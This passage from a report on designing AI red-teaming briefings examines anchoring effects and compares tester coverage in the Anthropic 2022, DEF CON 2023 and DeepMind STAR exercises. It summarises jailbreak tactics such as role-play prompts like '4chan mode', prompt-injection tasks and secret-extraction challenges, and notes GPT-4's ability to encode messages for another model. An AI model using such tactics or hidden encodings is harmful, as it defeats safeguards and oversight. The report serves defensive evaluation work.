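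"Blindly" also exaggerates how little the government specialists would have known without the documents. They would still have known the published jailbreaks and remembered what worked on other companies' models. Because the goal was to defeat particular safeguards, the account contains almost no evidence about whether the same people, left to themselves, would have found a very different problem.

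A fair comparison would give two similarly skilled teams the same model, access and hours, but give the documents to only one. It would compare the kinds of problems each team found as well as the number. A developer might reasonably decline to use scarce experts for this before a launch, but without such a test the claim rests on the judgement of people who were there. They are well placed to judge, though Anthropic also had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

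Real attackers don't receive a briefing, so a briefed team may find failures that no outsider would reach, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI had also switched off account bans for the UK testers. Towards the end of the testing, developing an attack that beat all the defences set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before the attack was ready. A developer should want its testers to know as much as possible when it is trying to find and repair weaknesses, but it also needs some testers who know only what an attacker would, so that it can estimate how likely an attack is.

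The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group in Washington, proposed a form of briefing that mostly avoids this problem. It asked the US government's AI safety institute to encourage developers to teach red teams the common methods of getting past safeguards. Attackers can learn these methods too, so the briefing saves testers time without giving them much of an unfair advantage.

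### Findings that somebody can act on

OpenAI's staff check testers' reports against the company's policies, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. If the briefing states the company's standard, testers and the company can discuss any disagreement before anyone spends time collecting examples.

Policies often need rewriting before testers can use them. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* starts with a rule against using a model for malicious cyberattacks. The institute suggests turning it into a testable requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It also recommends specifying the attackers under consideration and any assumptions about them.

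Developers can then use the results in larger decisions. In 2025 the AI Security Institute described how to feed red-teaming results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the obstacles created by safeguards discourage real-world misuse. A result such as "seven hours of expert time" could go into such an estimate, whereas screenshots of alarming outputs are hard to use.

Agreed targets also make results comparable. The institute could compare 10 minutes with seven hours because it looked for the same thing both times, a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. If one tester had looked for insults and the other for weapons advice, comparing the two times would have meant little. Feffer and colleagues argue that exercises with different instructions are not comparable.

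However, some useful findings don't fall under any policy. Testers of GPT-4 discovered that it could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of the Base64 encoding. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this prompted OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another to read. The testers only had to reach someone who saw why the ability might matter and could order more work, even if the model had broken no rule.

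Having someone responsible for each finding matters more than fitting it into a category. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls red teaming "performative" when an organisation has no process for tracking problems, ranking them, fixing them and checking the fixes. It adds that an organisation can benefit from knowing about a problem even if it doesn't fix it. A briefing should say who will read the reports and what decisions depend on them, but it shouldn't tell testers to discard findings that fit none of its categories.

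### The argument from cybersecurity

Some security researchers think AI red teams get too little direction. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older practice of red teaming computer networks. They use an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, in which none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a cyber team and its client normally settle the scope and the threat model. All the AI papers reported attacking an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

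A cyber team starts with a particular kind of attacker and uses intelligence about real criminals and records from the client's systems to work out that attacker's goals, resources and methods. It then imitates the attacker and looks for the weaknesses the attacker would be most likely to exploit. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI teams define their threat model as specifically as possible, adhere to it, and update their profiles of attackers often. They repeat a criticism that jailbreak researchers celebrate small gains in success rates without asking whether an attacker could get the same information from a web search. In an earlier submission to NIST, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) asked that the agency's guidance present threat modelling as essential for deciding what red teams should test first.

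The review measures what researchers publish, which may differ from what teams do. A paper can leave out planning meetings, and both OpenAI and Microsoft describe some form of threat modelling in their own work. The web search question is still useful in any briefing. A tester can waste a day extracting a recipe that anyone can find in a library, and a developer can prevent this by stating what an attacker already has.

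Sinha and colleagues also respond to the objection that AI differs so much from ordinary software that security methods would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. They reply that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it lies in the model or in the software around it. This is persuasive about attackers, but it doesn't help with the woman who asks Marigold about the same mole every night, because she isn't attacking anything and no intelligence report will describe her. They recognise that AI can harm people's mental health and advise teams to consult psychologists when testing for such harms. They also observe that models routinely fail in ways people don't predict, which is a reason to doubt that a team should always keep closely to its threat model.

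When Feffer and colleagues gave attack software broader or narrower descriptions of a harm, the narrower ones did not reliably produce more successful attacks on models. One reason was that naming a notorious danger made a well-guarded model more likely to refuse. The researchers varied only the description of the harm, though, and a detailed profile of the attacker might work differently.

### Whose priorities?

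According to Sinha and colleagues, the organisation that commissions a red-teaming test (the host) is responsible for deciding what to prioritise, and the red team should put the host's goals first. This is usually sensible in traditional cybersecurity, because the tests mainly concern harm to the host itself, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. If a bank ranks its risks badly, for example, the bank itself suffers much of the resulting harm.

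The people a chatbot harms are often customers or strangers. A developer may sincerely want to protect them and still give more weight to harms that would bring lawsuits, newspaper stories or new regulation than to a slow harm that nobody would trace back to the company. It may also hesitate to list a problem that comes from something customers like, such as a chatbot that is always available and never gets bored. Outsiders would struggle to prove that these incentives shaped a particular list, because they often can't see it and because the company may have ranked a harm low after judging it unlikely.

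One response is to involve more people in choosing which harms to prioritise. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a summary of a report on red teaming generative AI, emphasises public involvement and differences in power. Majumdar and colleagues want testers to start much earlier, when someone first proposes a system, and to ask whose interests it serves and whether the problem needs AI at all. It is hard to raise that last question in a briefing for testers of a finished product. Under their proposal, the organisation would still decide which objections to accept, but it would hear them before paying to build the system.

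Outside evaluators who set their own priorities are a stronger check, as long as they have access to the models. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. A month later, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a report that the Trump administration had withdrawn a request to American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Both companies and foreign governments can therefore affect whether the institute can act on its priorities before a launch.

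Government testers also bring their own priorities. Anthropic values CAISI and the UK institute for their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. That expertise prepares them well to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but less obviously to notice that a woman is losing sleep over a harmless mole.

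## What anchoring is, and what it is not

Weapons specialists may overlook the woman and her mole because they lack the training to notice her, or because they read a briefing about weapons and stopped thinking about anything else. Only the second cause is anchoring, and a developer that mistakes it for missing expertise may hire psychologists when it needed to rewrite the briefing. The term comes from psychology, where it first described how people estimate numbers.

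### Estimates that stay close to a starting number

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune being spun to get an arbitrary number between 0 and 100. Each person first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. Rewarding people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

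Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people begin at a starting value and adjust it too little. People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, presumably because the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. The correct answer is 40,320. Something similar could happen to a tester who has had no briefing but finds a good jailbreak on Monday morning and spends the week on variations of it.

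*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. The anchors were true limits instead of random numbers. People who learned that Chicago had more than 200,000 residents estimated its population at about 1.03 million on average, while those who learned that it had fewer than 5 million estimated about 3 million. These anchors are more like a briefing than the wheel is, because they are correct and a sensible person might use them. Someone who hears "more than 200,000" may reasonably suspect that the answer isn't 50 times larger. Similarly, a tester who reads a list of harms may reasonably suspect that the developer listed them because the model is weak there.

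Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 measurements from the literature in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. The average effect was about 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary), and it stayed large after they allowed for journals' preference for positive results. They found evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when the starting number is random, as on the wheel, and when people have an incentive to be accurate, which Tversky and Kahneman had not seen. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from the starting number, as the original explanation requires.

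Few briefings give testers a number to start from. A sample finding rated "high" might pull later ratings upwards, but a briefing's effect on the ideas testers come up with matters more.

### Examples that designers copy

In 1991, Jansson and Smith gave student designers problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, half of the participants received only the problem, and the other half also saw a picture of an example design. Across four problems, people who had seen the example used its features unusually often. They copied some features that contradicted the brief, even after being told to avoid particular features of the example.

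Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2022) quotes their definition of it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces. The finding depends on the comparison with students who saw no example. Most coffee cups have a lid, so a lid in a design doesn't show fixation unless we know how often students draw lids unprompted.

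Examples can also help. Benami and Jin showed people a bicycle when asking them to replace the oars on a human-powered boat, and found that the example stimulated creative ideas. Perttula and Sipila found that common examples caused fixation while novel ones did not. The results conflict, and it isn't clear that one rule explains them all.

Marigold's briefing also had an example, the cold remedy with a second dose of paracetamol. If the design results carry over, testers will submit many more pairs of products with a shared ingredient than they would have thought of alone. Some of those may be valuable. But repetition is a bigger problem for a red team, which has to find many kinds of failure, than for a designer, who has to produce only one good cup and may do well by copying a decent example.

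### A list with missing branches

An experiment on cars that won't start is the closest parallel to what a list of harms might do. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied a kind of diagram that engineers use to sort possible failures into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

College students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw the full version, which had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with three of the named branches missing. All the students estimated how 100 failures would divide among the branches they saw.

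Students who saw the full diagram attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". A shorter diagram left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%. Students who saw this version put it at 14.0%. They assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

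Slovic and colleagues then ran the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column below shows how much of the necessary increase in "all other problems" each group made.

| Who | Branches missing | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had | Part of the increase made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | | |
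| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made 41% of the increase and the students with the same diagram made 16%. But 29 mechanics are too few to put much weight on the difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports a middle position. In its first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened list but still didn't fully correct for it.

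The problem arose even though the students' instructions warned them that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tests three explanations: unlisted causes come to mind less easily, people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or people have expectations about what a credible diagram contains. The first was the main reason. Uncertainty about the branches contributed in some cases, and credibility explained none of the effect. So a line in a briefing saying that the list of harms is incomplete may do little to bring the missing harms to mind.

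Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch was more important when it was split into smaller ones. A taxonomy with five headings for weapons and one for mental health might therefore lead a team to give weapons more importance, even if nobody intended that. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Similarly, a manager who reads a red team's report with only four categories might conclude that the chatbot is fairly safe.

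Still, these people were estimating how often failures occur, not looking for them. A tester who comes across a bad reply can see it on the screen, even if the briefing didn't list that kind of failure. This suggests that a briefing does less damage than a shortened diagram. But most drivers have heard of a faulty ignition, whereas nobody may have heard of the failure that a red team needs to find, which suggests that a briefing could do more damage.

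### Defining anchoring by a briefing

Ahmad and colleagues use the word approvingly, writing that starting hypotheses "can anchor the findings" of an exercise by giving a clear rationale for testing and emphasising specific areas. A rationale does help testers interpret what they find. For example, a transcript in which a chatbot explains the dose of a sedative is hard to interpret until somebody says whom it might harm and how. But emphasising one area also draws attention away from others, and testers can't easily use the rationale without being influenced by the emphasis.

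In this report, anchoring means a briefing's effect on what testers think of and notice, beyond the limits the briefing sets on purpose. Suppose a tester tests the same model twice, with the same hours, access, pay and reporting form but a different briefing. If she tries different things, or notices different things in the replies, and neither briefing included instructions to do so, the difference is anchoring.

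Nobody can run that experiment exactly, because she would remember the first round. A developer can come close by randomly assigning testers to two versions of the briefing. With enough testers, differences in skill roughly average out. An AI tester makes the comparison easier because it can start each round with no memory of the last, but it may not respond to a list of harms the way a person does.

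The two versions of the briefing have to set the same limits. If the pharmacy chain compared Marigold's briefing with a blank page, it would mostly measure whether testers obey the instructions about medicines and illegal drugs. A better comparison keeps both instructions in both versions and removes only the list of four harms from one. The chain can then compare how testers used the two days they could spend as they liked, and what they noticed on all five days.

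Testers wouldn't be free of anchors without a briefing. They arrive with last week's headlines and their favourite jailbreaks in mind, and the multiplication experiment suggests that their own first steps would influence the later ones. So one briefing can anchor testers more than another, but there are no unanchored testers to compare them with.

### Measuring how narrow the testing became

A developer can compare two groups by logging how many hours each one spends on every kind of harm. The effort share for a kind of harm is the fraction of a group's total hours spent on it. If a group spends 10 of its 40 hours on emergencies, its effort share for emergencies is 0.25.

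Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced to measure information, turns a set of shares into one number for how evenly the effort is spread. Writing p₁, p₂ and so on for the shares, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A category with no hours contributes nothing. If all the effort goes to one category, H is 0. An even split between two categories gives 1 bit, and an even split among four gives 2.

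Suppose each Marigold tester has 16 free hours. Each tester without the list of harms spends 4 hours on each of four categories: emergencies, self-harm, customers who write poor English, and something that wasn't on the list, such as lonely customers. Each category's share is 0.25, and the base-2 logarithm of 0.25 is −2, so each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and H is 2 bits. Each tester with the list spends 8 hours on emergencies, 4 on self-harm, 4 on poor English and none on anything else. Emergencies contribute 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the other two contribute 0.5 each, so H is 1.5 bits.

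The drop from 2 bits to 1.5 is narrowing, meaning that testers spread their effort less evenly. It doesn't show whether anything went wrong. Perhaps the eight hours on emergencies uncovered the antacid reply to the man with chest pain, and time spent on lonely customers would have uncovered nothing.

Loss means that testers missed unlisted failures they would otherwise have found. To estimate it, the chain needs to know how often testers find failures when they work on unlisted subjects. Suppose they find one every 20 hours. Ten testers without the list spend 40 hours in total on such subjects and can expect to find two failures, while ten testers with the list can expect to find none. The expected loss is two failures, which the chain can weigh against whatever the second group gained from its extra 40 hours on emergencies. With only one tester in each group, the expected loss would be a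 fifth of a failure, which chance would easily hide.

Loss can occur without any narrowing. If the testers with the list had spent 4 hours on each of its four harms, their entropy would have been 2 bits, the same as for the testers without the list, but they would have spent no time on lonely customers. The formula treats all categories alike, so a developer has to check separately how much time went to things the briefing didn't mention.

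Entropy also depends on who draws up the categories. If an analyst splits the first group's 4 hours on emergencies into 2 hours on heart attacks and 2 on strokes, H rises from 2 bits to 2.25, although the testers did nothing differently. Both groups therefore need the same categories, preferably drawn up by someone who doesn't know which group wrote which transcript. And because entropy is calculated only from hours, it can't show that a tester spent an afternoon with a lonely customer without realising that anything was wrong.

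### Other reasons why testing is narrow

A log of hours can't show why a team concentrated on medicines. At least five things other than anchoring could explain it.

Testers may be obeying a stated limit. If the pharmacy chain asks for three days of testing on medicines and gets them, the briefing has worked as intended. If that limit was a bad one, the fault is in the chain's choice rather than the testers' attention, and the chain should set a better limit.

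Paying testers per finding rewards whatever is quickest to find and easiest to get accepted, such as the jailbreaks at DEF CON. To check whether this is why testers cluster, a developer can keep the same briefing and pay by the hour instead. If the testers then spread out, the pay scheme caused the clustering.

Lack of expertise is harder to separate from anchoring, because knowledge also seems to protect people somewhat against a shortened list. One check is to show a tester the missed failure after the engagement and ask whether it's harmful. A tester who recognises the harm at once had the knowledge but was looking elsewhere, while one who still sees nothing wrong needed training or a colleague from another field. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is as models improve, so this distinction will matter more. Slovic and colleagues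 warn that experts can be slow to detect gradual, cumulative effects, such as the damage acid rain does to ecosystems. Lost sleep over a mole builds up in much the same way.

The interface may make some tests easy and others nearly impossible. Ahmad and colleagues explain that direct access through code lets testers automate their attempts, while the finished product keeps testing close to what customers will do. OpenAI has also used platforms that show several replies to one prompt side by side, which helps testers see whether a model is inconsistent but probably encourages short exchanges. A developer can test the interface's effect by giving the same briefing to people using different interfaces. The result will be harder to interpret if an interface includes set questions about each reply, as one of OpenAI's did, because those questions are partly a briefing.

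Finally, a reporting form may have no place for what a tester found. If it has space for only one prompt and one reply, a problem that develops over thirty conversations won't fit. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the documentation will have to change as conversations get longer and models call on other systems. Because the tester noticed the problem, an interview at the end of the engagement may recover it. A form can also cause anchoring, in which case the tester never notices the problem.

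### Three cases

All three cases are invented, and all three involve Marigold.

In the first case, a tester never asks about getting high on cough medicine. The briefing asked her to leave illegal drugs alone, but cough medicine is legal and the pharmacy sells it. Her log shows that she spent no time on it, but not why. If she thought the instruction covered cough medicine, she misread it, and the chain should word it more precisely. If she knew cough medicine was allowed, but the instruction made drug misuse seem already dealt with and so she never thought to ask about it, that is anchoring. The chain would have to ask her which it was, and she might not know.

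In the second, the chain pays $40 per finding, and most of the reports describe two products with the same ingredient, just like the example in the briefing. The chain wants to know whether to blame the money or the example, so it sets up four groups:

| | No example in the briefing | Example in the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 10% of reports are about shared ingredients | 30% |
| Pay per finding | 40% | 80% |

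With hourly pay, the example adds 20 percentage points, which is anchoring. Paying per finding adds 30 points even without an example, so that effect is not anchoring. Together they add 70 points, 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The example suggested an easy kind of finding, and the money gave testers a reason to repeat it. The extra 20 points can't be attributed to either one alone, since removing the example or the per-finding payment would eliminate them.

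In the third case, no tester discovers the pattern of a woman asking about her mole every night for a month, because the app deletes each conversation when the tester closes it and the engagement lasts five days. Testers without the list of harms miss it too, so the list isn't the cause.

The chain then gives everyone saved conversations that they can continue as if weeks had passed. Several testers without the list invent customers who keep coming back with the same worry. The testers with the list use the saved conversations to check whether Marigold remembers which medicines a customer takes. This time the list has made a difference that the briefing didn't call for.

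One tester with the list does read a month of the woman's conversations but reports nothing. If the conversations troubled the tester but she could find no broken rule, she was following the briefing's definition of a finding, and the chain should change that definition. If she only checked each of the thirty kind, accurate replies for mistakes about medicines and moved on, the briefing had anchored her.

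## What testers found under open-ended and directed instructions

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared human testers with and without a list of harms, as the one proposed for Marigold would. Feffer and colleagues write that little earlier work looks at how the wording of instructions affects crowdworkers who attack AI systems, and the attackers in their own experiment were software. Their appendix also lists few open-ended exercises with human testers, 5 compared with 21 aimed at specific categories of harm.

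The remaining evidence comes from a handful of exercises in which people worked under different instructions but also tested different models for different pay. Three of them left enough data to show what testers tried: an Anthropic crowdwork study published in 2022, a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, and a Google DeepMind study from January 2024. The models are long obsolete, so what people chose to attack and what they never thought of now matter more than how many attacks worked.

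### Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 people in the United States, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Each attack was a short text conversation with an AI assistant. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

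Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave them a short list of example topics. They told workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. They did not define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective, and left the judgement to the workers. They also left the choice of topic open so that workers could avoid subjects they found too distressing.

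Reviewers later labelled 1,000 of the attacks, choosing up to two of 20 tags for each. The five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the less common. Most of the top five are things a nasty person might say, which is roughly what the instructions asked for. The instructions named no particular harm, but they may still have steered people towards insults and away from, for example, bad medical advice. Insults may also be what most people think of first when asked to make a chatbot misbehave. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations because they had no second group with differently worded instructions.

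The reviewers also used the tag "Other" often, although the researchers had built the list from published taxonomies, the content rules of internet companies and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data. Some of the "Other" attacks may have been too vague to label. But the researchers also found small groups of attacks they hadn't expected, including some about animal abuse and some that sought misinformation in subtle ways. They would probably have missed some of these if they had assigned each worker one of the 20 tags. They suggest using a taxonomy for some of the testing and giving testers freedom for the rest.

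The workers also left large gaps. The models were trained partly on Python code, yet no attack in the dataset targeted their ability to write code, for example by asking for a program that would flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. Ganguli and colleagues say they could have mentioned such attacks in the instructions, but they "erred on the side of being less prescriptive" to encourage creativity. They add that it is unclear how to strike the right balance.

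They might have done better to add the sentence "The assistant can also write computer programs" to the instructions than to name the attack or stay silent. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and a worker who had never seen a chatbot write a program had little reason to ask for one. The added sentence would have told workers about this ability without telling them which harm to look for.

The workers also missed role-play attacks. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found that they could get a model to play a malevolent character by telling it to enter "4chan mode", after an internet forum known for offensive posts. This worked on the models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The crowdworkers attacked models of that type 7,871 times, but the released data contain no attacks like it. The staff knew how the company had trained the models and may have guessed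 that a model trained to be helpful would also comply with this request. If so, the workers missed the attack because they lacked that knowledge, and a shorter or vaguer briefing would not have given it to them.

Pay also made the testing narrower. On Mechanical Turk, workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however long the set took, so faster workers earned more per hour. Some reused the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing X and Y each time. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so most of the ideas in this large dataset came from a small group.

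### Twenty-one tasks at DEF CON, 2023

The DEF CON contest of August 2023, held a year before the one in which hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, gave testers very different instructions. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested models from eight organisations. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 set tasks as possible. The tasks appeared in random order. Judges awarded points for successful attempts, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

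The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of all 21 tasks, most of them a sentence or two long. Testers had to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, do a sum wrong, recommend a bad security habit, or describe a made-up ocean or mountain range as real. In another task, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the tester had to talk it into granting administrator rights. The wording also set the standard of proof by requiring testers to choose political or legal falsehoods that a judge could check on Wikipedia.

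Two of the tasks concerned prompt injection, in which a tester gets a model to wrongly treat text as instructions. In one, testers had to repeat a known trick. In the other, they could elicit any harmful response but could not use the techniques on the organisers' handout, which is an unusual way to direct people. The second task produced 678 conversations and the first produced 643.

Testers divided their conversations unevenly across the list. They held 17,469 conversations, so an equal split would have given each task about 830. The credit card task got 2,350, bad arithmetic 1,668 and the systems administrator task 1,378. Only 191 conversations dealt with overcorrection, in which a model treats a question about a minority group differently from the same question about a majority group. Testers had to show both replies for that task, which is more work than showing a wrong sum. The wording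 did not give the credit card task priority, and people probably chose what looked quick, entertaining or worth points. They may also have restarted difficult tasks many times, so the counts don't show how much time each task received.

A contest with set tasks still produced a finding that no task had asked for. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' final report. The most successful tactics included asking for a role play or a story and speaking with authority about a subject, after which a model might agree with something false. The organisers noticed that ordinary people do much the same by accident when they tell a chatbot about their lives and opinions before asking a question, and may then get the answer they want to hear instead of the correct one. The organisers could see this because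 they read conversations from many tasks together, while a tester with one task and 50 minutes would have seen only that a tactic worked.

Role play, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had missed, was one of the most effective tactics in the contest. The contestants included many hackers, and by then ChatGPT had been public for more than eight months, during which people had shared their favourite tricks online. Either fact could explain the change, even if the instructions had no effect.

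### Instructions assembled from parts, 2024

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted more control over where testers went. In Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, they argue that people with open-ended instructions drift towards familiar weaknesses or ones they can easily exploit, and that rewards for obvious harms make this worse. Their remedy was parameterised instructions, with software filling in the variables. Each tester received up to five:

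- a rule from the company's safety policy for the chatbot to break;
- how hard to push, at a low, medium or high level;
- a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment;
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting;
- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes.

One tester, for example, had to get the chatbot to help with something physically dangerous while pretending to want to learn something. The tester had to push as hard as possible, which could include begging, threatening or tricking the chatbot. Even with these detailed instructions, the tester chose the topic, either freely or from a public list of suggestions.

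In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model, averaging about 16 turns each. The researchers paid them for their time, at or above the local living wage, so nobody earned more by rushing. The group variable had 15 settings, covering race, gender and combinations of the two. With three levels of pressure, this gave 45 different assignments for a single rule about hate speech, not counting variations in use or topic.

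The method worked well for the questions the researchers designed it to answer. Testers covered the groups fairly evenly, except for three for which the researchers could not recruit enough people. This even coverage revealed that the model was no more likely to produce stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another, but was more likely to produce them about women of colour than about white men. A team that tested race and gender separately would have missed this. The researchers did not need to predict the result to find it; they only had to include race and gender on the list and test them in combination.

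Written rules did not make it much easier to judge whether an attack succeeded. Reviewers of Anthropic's attacks, who had no definition of harm, scored 0.49 on a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, once their ratings were reduced to yes or no. STAR's reviewers, who had specific rules, scored 0.47 on a similar scale. The two measures differ slightly, so the gap between the scores is not meaningful, but STAR's reviewers still disagreed, for instance, about whether a short story that contains a stereotype promotes it.

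Reviewers from the group under attack thought the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, while reviewers from other groups thought so in about 40%.

After each conversation, testers also recorded whether the chatbot had broken any rule besides the assigned one. This takes little extra work and can catch failures outside the assignment, but only those that some rule covers.

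Weidinger and colleagues limited themselves to five variables because people can keep only so many in mind at once. They also expect that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such tight instructions, so they suggest that specialists treat the variables as ideas to start from.

### Three datasets on one map

Weidinger and colleagues then compared STAR with the two earlier exercises. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each of the three and added a fourth set of real conversations from 2023 that users had flagged because a Google model had behaved badly. Software converted each conversation into a list of numbers, so that those on similar subjects had similar numbers, and placed them all on a flat map. It then divided the map into 20 clusters, a number the researchers had fixed in advance. Reviewers read the clusters and named them.

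The researchers published how many conversations from each set fell into each cluster. The shares below come from those counts.

| Source | Conversations | Three largest clusters | Share in those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 3,767 | Help with malicious acts (797), creative and sexual writing (613), crime (564) | 52% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 3,883 | Refusals and AI training (682), personal and financial data (494), passwords and account security (476) | 43% |
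| STAR, 2024 | 3,976 | Gender and race bias (1,013), racism (645), medicine and wellness (564) | 56% |
| Flagged by users, 2023 | 3,165 | Advice and recommendations (954), image analysis and software (426), refusals and AI training (347) | 55% |

STAR's testers were the most concentrated and DEF CON's the least. Entropy over all 20 clusters gives the same order, with 3.3 bits for STAR, 3.4 for Anthropic and 3.7 for DEF CON, out of a possible 4.3. Weidinger and colleagues say in one passage that STAR's conversations are less clustered than the others, and in another that they are similarly clustered. They judged this by looking at the map, and the counts don't support the first description.

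STAR's testers were instructed to focus mainly on hate speech and stereotypes, and those subjects filled its largest clusters, so its concentrated result isn't a failure. The clusters can also be misleading because the software may split one subject into several. Three clusters on bias, racism or hatred of particular groups together hold 51% of STAR's conversations. Three others, on crime, malicious requests, and drugs or explosives, hold 45% of Anthropic's. DEF CON's clusters on personal data and passwords hold 25% of its conversations. However the clusters are grouped, DEF CON's conversations are the most widely spread across subjects.

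From this comparison, Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions "do not provide broader coverage" than highly structured ones. They point out that Anthropic's and DEF CON's testers, whose instructions they consider more open-ended, concentrated on areas that weren't described as key targets, such as malicious use and leaks of personal information.

Many of the DEF CON testers were plainly doing what the organisers had told them to do. The organisers had explicitly asked for a hidden credit card number, and that task took up 13% of the contest's conversations. The cluster for personal and financial data also holds 13% of the DEF CON sample. Bad arithmetic took up 10% of the contest, and the mathematics cluster holds 9% of the sample. The match is only rough, because a cluster isn't the same thing as a task.

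If DEF CON counts as directed testing, only Anthropic's dataset is open-ended, and it sits between the two directed ones. One dataset can't establish a rule about open-ended instructions, and the three differed in nearly every other way too. Anthropic's workers attacked research models before most people had used a chatbot, and many of them were paid by the set. DEF CON's contestants had 50 minutes, a prize to win and eight unlabelled models, some with little safety training. STAR's testers worked for an hourly wage against a single model with a safety policy. The software that drew the map may also have picked up differences in the models' writing styles as well as in the subjects. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets and did not vary the method experimentally.

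The comparison does at least show that freedom to choose their own subjects did not, by itself, lead testers in 2022 to test widely. The widest testing of the three came from a long and varied list, which counts against the idea that any list narrows a team's attention. DEF CON's list had 21 entries, from arithmetic to surveillance to child marriage, and probably led many people to test subjects they would not have chosen. A list of four harms, like Marigold's, leaves much more out.

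### What users complained about

The fourth dataset, made up of conversations that users flagged, is the most worrying for a red team. Two clusters, "advice and recommendations" and "image analysis and software", account for 44% of these conversations but only 0.6% of Anthropic's, 0.7% of DEF CON's and 1.3% of STAR's. Whatever their instructions, testers in all three exercises rarely covered the subjects that drew the most complaints.

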